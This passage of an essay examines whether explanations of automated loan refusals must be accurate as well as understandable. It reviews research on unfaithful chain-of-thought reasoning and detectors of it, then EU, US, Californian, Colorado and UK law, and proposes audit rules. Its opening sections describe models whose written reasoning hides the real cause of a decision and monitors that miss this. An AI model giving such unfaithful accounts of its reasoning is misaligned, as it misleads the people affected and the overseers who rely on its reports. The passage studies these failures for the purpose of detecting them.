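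Someone who relied on the model's explanations would predict 92 of the 100 decisions correctly. If they would have got 70 right without the explanations, the NSG is 22/30, or about 73%, which is twice the best score in the study. A hint experiment would cover only the eight cases in which the postcode changed the decision, and the explanations would fail in all of them. Our applicant, who would have scored exactly 10 without the flag, is one of the eight. Explanations can therefore score well on average and still mislead the people who have most reason to ask for them.

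A cue can also affect a decision through the stated reasoning instead of bypassing it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that at each step in a chain of thought, a model could write something that supports one answer or another. A hint can tilt many of these choices slightly, and every step will still look reasonable. In our case, a model that has read the flagged postcode might dwell on the missed payment and call it a serious warning. For the neighbour, it might call the same payment a minor lapse. A reader would find no logical gap in either chain of thought and could detect the fault only by comparing the two.

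Whether this is good enough depends on what people want the text for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety analyses may not need a chain of thought to record every step accurately. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that models can use for tasks requiring planning or memory, and studying how they use it. This is reasonable for someone watching for a model that is planning something harmful over many steps, because the model may need to write the plan down to carry it out. It helps our applicant much less, because refusing a loan takes very little working and the model can act on the postcode without writing anything about it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning was less monitorable, so developers can't assume that even watching for harmful plans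 will work.

### Checking the text against the computation

Several research groups now try to compare what a chain of thought presents as its reasoning with what the model relied on. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, begin by mapping which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. They then measure how much the model's probability of writing each step depends on all the steps before it. They divide this total dependence, D, into two parts:

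D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ comes from steps that, according to the map, support the later one, and D₁ comes from everything else the model has written. The share D₁/D measures unfaithfulness. Suppose a chain of thought notes the flagged postcode, then argues for refusal based only on the missed payment. If removing the postcode sentence makes "refuse" much less likely, the model was relying on a step that its argument doesn't use.

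Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when the answers depended more on the written steps. The link with correctness was weak or inconsistent, so a right answer is not reliable evidence of a faithful chain of thought. Their measure would detect a model that mentions the postcode and then ignores it in the argument, but not one that never writes about the postcode, because it measures only dependence on the written steps and takes the applicant's file as given.

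Researchers have to look at the model's internal states to detect a cause that never appears in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to do this. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The lens estimates how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect what the model writes later, averaged over many ordinary texts. Researchers can then translate the numbers into the words those numbers make the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them.

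In psychology, a "global workspace" is a shared store of information that many mental processes can use at once. If Gurnee and colleagues are right that the states a model can put into words form something similar, then a model might be able to report on those states but not on the rest of its processing. That would fit the arithmetic case, but it wouldn't show that the model's reports on those states are accurate.

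Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the lens to build a detector of unfaithful chains of thought in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They collected pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one faithful and one unfaithful, and used the lens to find words that distinguished the model's internal states in the two cases. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful chains. They then trained a simple classifier on how strongly the states matched the distinguishing words at each layer and stage of the chain of thought.

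The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over five datasets, the new detector scored about 75% with one model and 74% with another, while the best existing methods scored about 65%. Language models that only read the text scored between 50% and 58%, so they could barely tell a faithful chain of thought from an unfaithful one. These models were fairly small, however, and larger ones might do better.

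A detector that is wrong a quarter of the time could help an auditor decide which cases to examine, but couldn't certify an individual letter. The paper's title also doesn't quite match the experiment. Wang and colleagues took finished chains of thought, most of which other models had written, and recorded the internal states of two small open models as they processed the texts. They found that unfaithful texts leave recognisable traces in a model that reads them, which is surprising and possibly useful but doesn't show what happened inside the models that wrote them. To check that for our lender's model, an auditor would need access to its internal states at the time it refused the loan, and companies that sell models as a service seldom give customers such access.

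## What do current laws require of an explanation?

A lender that rents a language model and cannot see inside it may be unable to say why it refused a loan. In the European Union this is also a legal problem, because applicants have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the complexity of its system doesn't excuse a lender from giving one. Laws elsewhere also require explanations, particularly of loan refusals, but they differ on whether an explanation must be accurate about the decision and whether the recipient must be able to understand it.

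### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

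The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, not in either article. A recital is an introductory passage that guides how a law is interpreted but creates no rights by itself. Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The firm later gave CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score showed very good credit standing, so this partial explanation did not tell her why she had been found not creditworthy.

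The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell CK more. The firm objected that the rest was a trade secret, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that CK already had enough information, although the firm had told her nothing more. CK took the council to court.

The Vienna court said that if people could not verify an explanation, any firm could send them a false one and the right would be useless. It appointed an expert, who said that CK should get the data the firm had used, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of the scores the firm had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. The Vienna court then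 asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their own case. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and must do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

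The Court applied the condition of accuracy to the mismatch in CK's case. If the firm had only failed to show CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could demand a copy under the general right of access to her data. But if the two results really differed, the firm also had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the result that led to the refusal. An account of the "equal weighting" behind the good score would not be enough, however clear it was. The Court's reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, because the Court held that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

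The Court also held that a firm cannot meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges compared translations of the GDPR and found that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish. The English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a firm can't choose to satisfy only one.

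The credit-history letter fails under this ruling because the lender's formula does not use length of credit history. The distance letter fails for the same reason, even though it predicts every current decision, because the Court requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. The missed-payment letter cites something the lender did use and gives a reasonable argument for refusing, but it omits the postcode. The formula letter is harder to judge. A judge might not consider a three-term formula "complex", but the lender would still have to tell the applicant what a postcode flag is and that it took off nine points.

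It is harder to say whether the income letter is enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This strongly supports counterfactual explanations, which a lender can find for any system it can run, even one that nobody understands. But an applicant who receives only the income letter does not learn that the lender used the postcode. A lender would be much safer sending the income and postcode letters together and adding that the missed payment also counted.

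The Court only partly answered the question of verification. People can use the general right of access to check that a firm's data about them is correct. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or require firms to give people enough information to test the explanation itself. Although the law requires the explanation to be accurate, the applicant may still have to trust that it is.

A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant gets. The Court held that the GDPR rules out blanket exclusions such as Austria's law, which generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. The procedure also helps with accuracy, because the authority or court can compare what the firm told the applicant with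 what the firm did.

The right has a large gap, because it covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. If a loan officer really weighs an application before refusing it, Article 22 does not apply. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendations is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. The right can also apply when one firm produces a score and another decides whether to lend. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This is why Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though the phone company had turned her down.

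### What a Dutch regulator makes of the duty

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how firms should carry out these duties, and it took comments until 26 May. It promised to publish the guidance later in the year in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop at a privacy conference that May. No final version seems to be out yet, so firms should treat the draft as a sign of how one regulator reads the law.

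Under the draft, a firm should always offer a general explanation, usually before it makes a decision, and people can request a specific one afterwards. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the specific explanation has to cover the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and the relationship between the data and the outcome, so our applicant would learn about the nine points. To keep this readable, the authority recommends a layered explanation, with a short overview first and more detail for anyone who clicks through.

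The authority illustrates the value of a specific explanation with a Finnish case, recounted in the trade publication PPC Land (2026). A man asked why a system had automatically rejected his loan application, and learned that it would have accepted him if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. These are true counterfactuals of the same kind as the postcode letter. The lender could presumably have cited a higher income at which the system would have accepted him instead, and then he might never have discovered the discrimination.

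The draft places systems on a scale from insightful to opaque. At the insightful end are small decision trees, small regression models (which add up weighted inputs) and systems with a limited number of rules. The authority's example is a model of house prices in Groningen:

Price = 100,000 + 5,000 × surface area in square metres

Each extra square metre adds €5,000 to the price. The model is linear, meaning that equal changes in the input produce equal changes in the output. It is also monotone, because a larger area never lowers the price, and it has few interacting factors. Our lender's score has all three properties. The middle of the scale includes larger versions of the same kinds of model, which a firm can make transparent with some effort, and some neural networks, which it can make partly transparent with additional techniques. Systems at the opaque end have many inputs whose effects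 are neither linear nor monotone, and no available technique recovers how those inputs relate to the outputs.

The additional techniques include SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. The authority doubts that any of them is enough, citing an interdisciplinary study that found none yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. A firm may therefore have to add information. PPC Land also reports a model sentence from the draft for telling an applicant that the requested loan amount had the most significant impact on the rejection. This is far better than the version the authority rejects ("You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1"), but the model sentence omits the baseline the lender used, and the ranking of the factors can depend on that baseline.

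Under the draft, a language model's own account of its answer does not count as an explanation. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 might answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This is correct, but it describes the answer rather than the system. The authority reasons that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training, and cites a 2024 paper for the claim that language models cannot explain themselves. That claim goes a little further than the evidence, since the study by Mayne and colleagues found that a model's self-explanations do help other models predict what it will do. The legal conclusion still seems right, because a firm has to explain the procedure it actually applied, and improving predictions by a few percentage points on average does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate for any one applicant.

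The authority finds that no technique yet seems to explain opaque systems sufficiently. It says that a firm must work out whether it can meet its duty to explain before it deploys such a system. If it can't, it should not let the system make these decisions alone. This resembles Rudin's demand for interpretable models, but the draft has no exception for opaque models that are more accurate.

It also seems stricter than the Court of Justice, which thought a counterfactual might be enough. A lender with an opaque network could change one item in an application at a time, record which changes lead to approval, and truthfully report the results. The authority could reply that a few such changes would not give any applicant a fair picture of a system with several hundred inputs. Neither the Court nor the authority has settled how complete a set of counterfactuals must be.

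The draft relies on an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. The rule is meant to help readers, but it may cause trouble for a lender that has only an estimate of what its network did. The lender would be overclaiming if it wrote "Your postcode was the main factor", but the ruling discourages it from writing "Your postcode may have been the main factor". It could instead report something it knows for certain, such as that the network accepted the same application with a different postcode.

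In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case about the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the authority found, among other things, that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about its automated decision-making. Uber has appealed, and Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the company strongly disagrees with the findings. The authority did not accuse Uber of giving drivers a false explanation, so the case shows that a firm can be fined for telling people too little, but not how a regulator would treat the credit-history letter.

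These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it lists when firms may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A firm could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would keep Article 15(1)(h), the basis of CK's right. Negotiations were still contested in April 2026, when PPC Land reported a Dutch government warning that some of the amendments would undermine core principles of data protection.

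### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Two of its articles concern explanations for different recipients.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act protects the deployer, the firm that uses a system. The builder of a high-risk system must make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". This explicitly requires the instructions to be both accurate and intelligible, but only in what they tell a deployer, such as a lender, about the system in general. Article 13 gives a loan applicant nothing directly. It could still help the applicant, because a lender that buys a network needs reliable information from the seller before it can explain anything to anyone.

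Article 86 gives anyone adversely affected by a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. It only implies that the explanation must be accurate, since an explanation of a system's role has to describe the role it really had. But a lender could describe that role truthfully ("The system calculated a score, and our policy is to refuse applicants who score under 10") without mentioning the postcode. Lawyers will probably argue first about whether the postcode is one of the main elements of the decision.

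Article 86 protects some people whom the GDPR does not, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. An applicant whose loan officer followed a system's recommendation could use it. In other respects, it is narrow. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that its practical effect may be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. The Act might not cover our lender's original formula at all, since its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would apply if the lender replaced the formula with a network trained on past loans, whereas the GDPR covers both the formula and the network.

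These provisions do not help most applicants yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 will now apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is less clear that the postponement covers it.

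### The American rule for refused credit

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rule for credit is older and more exact than any in Europe. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't meet this requirement by writing only that the applicant fell short of its minimum score or internal standards.

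The official commentary on the regulation requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". The credit-history letter would break these requirements, and so would the income letter if the postcode was a principal reason.

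The same standard applies when people decide. If a loan officer judges an application without a scoring system, the stated reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's file that the officer actually reviewed. For decades, American lenders have had to give true reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision, which makes it harder to argue that this requirement holds machines to a special standard.

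The commentary describes two acceptable baselines for selecting the principal reasons from a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method has to give substantially similar results. Suppose that people who only just qualified for our lender's loans on average gained 16.8 points for income, lost 3 for missed payments and lost 3.6 for postcodes, for a score of 10.2.

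| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| Missed payments | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Postcode | −9 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Score | 1 | 10.2 | −9.2 |

The lender should name the postcode first and the missed payment second. It could not make the postcode disappear by comparing the applicant only with successful people from flagged areas, because neither approved method uses that group. European law has nothing so specific. (Whether a lender may use postcodes at all, when they can stand in for race, is a separate question under the same Act.)

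The American rule sets a lower standard for intelligibility. A lender has to present the reasons clearly and conspicuously, in a reasonably understandable format, but need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence", for example, even though "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. Nor does it have to state the size of the effect or what would have changed the result. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone. An applicant might get a notice listing "area of residence" and "missed payment", which is accurate but almost useless for deciding what to do next.

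The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in charge of Regulation B, has issued two circulars on how it applies to algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, the Bureau took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague statement of reasons by saying its model is too complex to understand. It added that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Circular 2023-03 covers the regulation's sample form, a checklist of reasons such as "limited credit experience" that makes it very easy to send the credit-history letter. A lender may not tick the nearest item if the real reason is different or more specific, even if that reason would surprise the applicant.

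Lenders should be careful about citing either circular as current policy, because both are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty of accuracy comes from the regulation and its official commentary, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

California's privacy regulator has written broader rules, which firms must follow from January 2027 when they use automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Someone affected can ask for a plain-language explanation of the technology's logic that lets them understand how it processed their personal information to produce an output about them. The rules thus connect the two conditions,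 since the explanation must describe what the technology did with the person's data in a way that the person can understand.

In some ways, the Californian right is weaker than the one recognized in CK. A firm may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to a court or regulator. Much of the right also won't apply to many lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal data governed by federal financial privacy law. Their applicants will mostly have to rely on Regulation B.

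Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2024 that would have required firms to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to say how, and how much, the AI system had contributed. This was stricter than Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, under which a lender might describe the system's role and say little about the reasons for its decision. But Colorado postponed the law and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027.

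The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that version's rules on automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes the UK rules as more permissive than EU law. For example, a firm can now make automated decisions on the basis of its own "legitimate interests", without a contract or the person's consent. But it must give the people affected information about those decisions and a way to contest them, including human review.

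A duty to provide information about a decision does little to specify how accurate or detailed the information must be. The UK has kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, so a refused applicant there could make the same argument as CK. But *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind UK courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. British judges may take it into account, and they seem unlikely to accept information about a logic that the firm did not apply. However, no British ruling yet contains the words "actually applied".

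| Law | Must the explanation be accurate about the decision? | Must the recipient be able to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes: the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes: a complex formula alone is not enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions must be correct, but they describe the system, not one decision | Yes, but the recipient is the firm using the system |
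| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Implied: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes: clear and meaningful |
| US Regulation B | Yes: the factors actually considered or scored, with no principal reason left out | Weakly: clear presentation, but no need to say how or why a factor counted |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Implied: how the technology processed this person's data | Yes: plain language |
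| UK law after the 2025 Act | Probably, but no British court has yet adopted the EU ruling | Yes: the UK kept the GDPR's requirement of intelligible information |

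## What would each reading require of developers and regulators?

Existing laws combine accuracy and intelligibility in different proportions, so it helps to compare three simpler rules that a legislature could impose on our lender. A satisfaction rule would require only that recipients find explanations satisfying, which is the crude form of the plausibility reading. An accuracy rule would require explanations to be accurate about the decision. A combined rule would require them to be both accurate and intelligible.

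### What a developer would have to do

Under the satisfaction rule, the lender's developers would work mainly on the letter. They might have a language model write one for each applicant and keep the styles that people like. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) offers ten design principles for explanations of roughly this kind, which would take the form of a dialogue, adapt to each user and limit how much information arrives at once. The paper does not propose a satisfaction rule, and it raises the problem of keeping such explanations faithful. But a developer could provide all three features without connecting the language model to the system that made the decision.

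The lender would then survey refused applicants, perhaps asking whether the letter's explanation satisfied them. It would record the letters, questions and answers, but would have no reason to keep the model.

The accuracy rule would require the lender either to use an interpretable model and take the letter directly from it, or to use an opaque model and test a post hoc method against it. Either way, the lender would have to store the inputs as the model received them, the version of the model and the letter, so that someone could re-run the decision later. For a feature attribution, it would also have to store the baseline.

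Re-running a decision is harder with some systems than with others. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, points out that a language model picks each next word partly by a random draw, so its output can change when the input does not. Other models update themselves as new data arrive. To re-run a decision, a lender would have to save or switch off the random draw and keep every old version of the model. If it rents the model, it would depend on the seller to do this.

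The lender would also have to state how often its explanations are wrong. It can test each counterfactual letter before sending it, so it has little excuse for errors in them. Attributions for a network are harder to check, but the lender could report how often removing the factor it named as largest changed the score more than removing any other factor did. It should report these rates separately for different groups. Suppose it checks 1,000 letters and finds 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. If all 30 were among the 200 sent to applicants from flagged postcodes, the rate for those applicants is 15%.

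The combined rule would add tests of what people can do with an explanation, instead of how they feel about it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a trial published by the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, shows what such a test might look like. The researchers gave 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and paid them for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Three of the decisions were mistaken refusals. In one, the algorithm had used wrong data about the applicant, and in the other two it had ignored favourable facts, such as an income of £280,000.

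One group saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm. Two other groups saw which factors it had used and how much each mattered, and a fourth also saw the exact rule. The table compares the first group with the fourth.

| Outcome | Data overview | Factors, data and exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 92% |
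| Challenged the refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 31% |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 85% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |

A lender that surveyed satisfaction would choose the fuller explanation, although people who saw it noticed fewer mistakes. This is also a problem for the accuracy rule, because the fuller explanation described the algorithm accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make an error harder to spot, or that people who see the algorithm's rule check whether it was followed, not whether it is a good rule.

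The trial's totals overstate the evidence against detailed explanations. In the two cases where detail did harm, the researchers counted a challenge as correct because their own analysis predicted that the applicant would keep up their payments. Participants could reach that answer just by thinking that £280,000 was plenty. In a real dispute, an applicant would also have to identify what the lender did wrong, and the fuller explanation was much better at teaching people which factor mattered most. A test under the combined rule should therefore cover predicting decisions, finding wrong data and objecting to a bad rule, since an explanation may help with one and hinder another.

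### What a regulator would have to check

| | Satisfaction rule | Accuracy rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must be able to | Repeat the survey | Re-run the decision and test each claim in the letter | Re-run the decision, test each claim and repeat the tests on readers |
| The lender must prove | That enough recipients are content | That each claim is true | That each claim is true and typical recipients can use the letter |
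| A breach is | A rating below the pass mark | A false claim, or records too poor to test it | Either of these, or a letter that typical recipients cannot use |

The burden of proof has to fall on the lender, because the applicant has only the letter. The regulator should treat deleting the model version that made the decision as a breach. Otherwise, a lender's best defence would be to delete old versions. Under the satisfaction rule, the lender could easily meet the burden, and an applicant who believed a false letter would have no grounds for complaint, because the lender had satisfied them.

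Lenders that rent their models are in a harder position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. American and Japanese guidance on managing models lets firms adjust their checks in such cases, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says firms should not consider a model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. The regulator could take a middle position on letters to applicants. A lender can test the income letter on a rented model without understanding the model, but it should not make claims about the model's internal process that it can't check.

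### An audit of one refusal

Suppose an inspector selects our applicant's case, loads the stored formula and inputs, gets a score of 1, and confirms that this matches the recorded refusal. If it did not match, the lender could not show that it was explaining the right system. The inspector then tests the claim in each letter. The last column gives invented results from a satisfaction survey.

| Letter | Test | Result | Accurate? | Satisfied applicants (invented) |
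|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Add 30 years of borrowing to the file | The score stays at 1 | No | 78% |
| Income | Raise income to 62,500 | 25 − 6 − 9 = 10, so the lender grants the loan | Yes | 74% |
| Postcode | Remove the flag | 16 − 6 = 10, so the lender grants the loan | Yes | 41% |
| Formula | Change each input in turn | The score moves by 4, 6 and 9 | Yes | 22% |

The letter that gives the formula takes the most work to check. Other formulas could also give our applicant a score of 1, so the inspector tests three changes, each starting from the original application: raising the income by 10,000 (score 5), removing the missed payment (score 7) and removing the flag (score 10). If the score is a weighted sum, these tests are enough to recover the weights. To confirm that it is a weighted sum, the inspector has to read the code or run many more cases.

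If the pass mark were 70%, the satisfaction rule would allow the credit-history and income letters and forbid the postcode and formula letters. The percentages are made up, but the experiments on empty and misleading explanations make the pattern believable. A lender that had been sending the postcode letter could comply by switching to a false one.

The accuracy rule would forbid only the credit-history letter. The lender could choose any of the others and would probably choose the income letter, so the applicant would never hear about the postcode. The combined rule might not prevent this, because the income letter is easy to understand. A test could expose the omission by asking readers whether the neighbour just outside the flagged area would get the loan. But a lender that designed its own test could ask only about applicants with different incomes. The law therefore also needs a disclosure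 rule that states which true reasons the lender must give.

### Which true reasons must the lender disclose?

Disclosing everything would work for a formula with three inputs but not for a network with several hundred. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a suggestion that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

A legislature could instead require the lender to name every decisive factor, meaning any factor that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different. It would have to define "different", since some income would always be high enough to get the loan. Suppose the comparison is with the average person who only just qualified, whose income is 42,000. With that income, our applicant would score 1.8. Without the missed payment, the score would be 7. Only removing the postcode flag reverses the decision, so the lender would have to name the flag.

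This rule fails when an applicant has several problems at once. Someone with the same income and postcode but three missed payments scores 16 − 18 − 9 = −11. Removing the flag gives −2, and removing all three missed payments gives 7. No factor is decisive, so the lender would have nothing to disclose.

The lender should therefore also have to name the factors that contributed most, measured against a baseline the regulator sets, as the American credit rule largely requires. Measured against people who only just qualified, the postcode and the missed payment together make up 91% of our applicant's shortfall. A regulator could require the lender to name enough factors to cover, say, 80% of the shortfall. The lender would then have to name both, and could add the income target as advice.

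A lender could try to get round this by splitting the flag into separate inputs for region, district and street, each taking three points off our applicant's score. No decision would change, but the missed payment would become the largest factor. The regulator should require lenders to group inputs that measure the same thing. A rule based on size can also miss a factor that is small but objectionable. If the flag took off only half a point, it would matter little to most applicants, but an auditor looking for discrimination would still need to know about it.

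### Explanations for different readers

An auditor and an applicant need different amounts of detail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors under which auditors and supervisors get more comprehensive technical information than policyholders. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) says that people who investigate a system or check its compliance demand the true reason for its decisions. It adds that they may be the least demanding about presentation, because they have a strong interest in understanding the system.

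These versions can differ in detail and still be equally true if every statement in a shorter version follows from the fullest one. The auditor might get the formula, the stored inputs, the baseline and the test results. A loan officer might get the points for each factor and a note on the kinds of applicant for whom the formula predicts badly. The applicant could get three sentences that all follow from the auditor's version: "Your postcode lowered your score most. Without the postcode flag, you would have got the loan. A missed payment also lowered your score."

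The credit-history letter does not follow from it, and neither does the distance letter, which replaces the flag with distance from a branch. The income letter does follow from it, so the disclosure rule has to apply to the applicant's version as well as the auditor's.

Simplifying an explanation can also make it too vague to test. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from the insurance supervisors, an insurer tells a customer that their driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, their type of vehicle 30% and their location 20%. The customer can't tell whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, and an auditor wouldn't know what comparison to make. "Compared with our average customer, your driving history added €80" is just as easy to read, and an auditor could check it.

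### Requirements precise enough to verify

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" is too vague for a developer to implement or an inspector to check. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) holds that a requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail, and how to verify it. Our lender's requirement might be: "With every refusal, the applicant receives a letter of at most 150 words that names each factor covered by the disclosure rule. Re-running the case confirms every claim in the letter. In tests, at least 80% of readers can say whether the neighbour would have got the loan."

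Some researchers want to go further and state explainability in formal logic, so that software can check it for every possible case. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use the example of a job applicant, a, who doesn't get an offer:

□ ( ¬offer → ⋁ Kₐ ( (α ∧ β) ◇→ₐ offer ) )

The formula means that whenever applicants get no offer, they know of an application that could have brought one. The box means "at every point in time", and ¬ means "not". The large ⋁ means that the rest must hold for at least one pair of attributes, α and β, with which the applicant could have applied. Kₐ means that the applicant knows what follows. The last arrow means that if the applicant had applied with those attributes, and as little else as possible had changed, the applicant might have received an offer.

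In the sense used here, an applicant knows something if it is true in every possible run of the system that would have looked the same to them so far. Suppose someone applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wanted someone for sales. If the system reveals the recruiter's preference afterwards, the applicant knows that applying for sales could have worked. If it doesn't, the process would have looked the same to them if the recruiter had wanted an accountant, so they don't know what to change.

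Finkbeiner and Siber also define a weaker requirement, under which the applicant must know that some other application could have succeeded but need not know which. A lender could meet such a requirement by writing only "A different application could have succeeded."

Even the stronger formula would allow the income letter, because it requires knowledge of only one change that works. The formula covers only changes in the applicant's own attributes, and Finkbeiner and Siber suggest that some people may want to narrow these to changes the applicant can make. That would produce practical advice, but it would also make it easier for our lender to leave out the postcode. The formula would guarantee disclosure only if it required knowledge of every factor that could have reversed the decision.

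The logic also assumes that applicants reason perfectly and know how the system works. The formula letter therefore counts as giving full knowledge even to an applicant who can't do the arithmetic, so the check doesn't test whether applicants can understand the letter. A false letter could even pass the check. If the lender sent the credit-history letter to exactly those applicants whose postcode had been decisive, a perfect reasoner who knew this could infer from the letter that postcode was the real cause. A regulator would still have to check the letter's wording against the decision.

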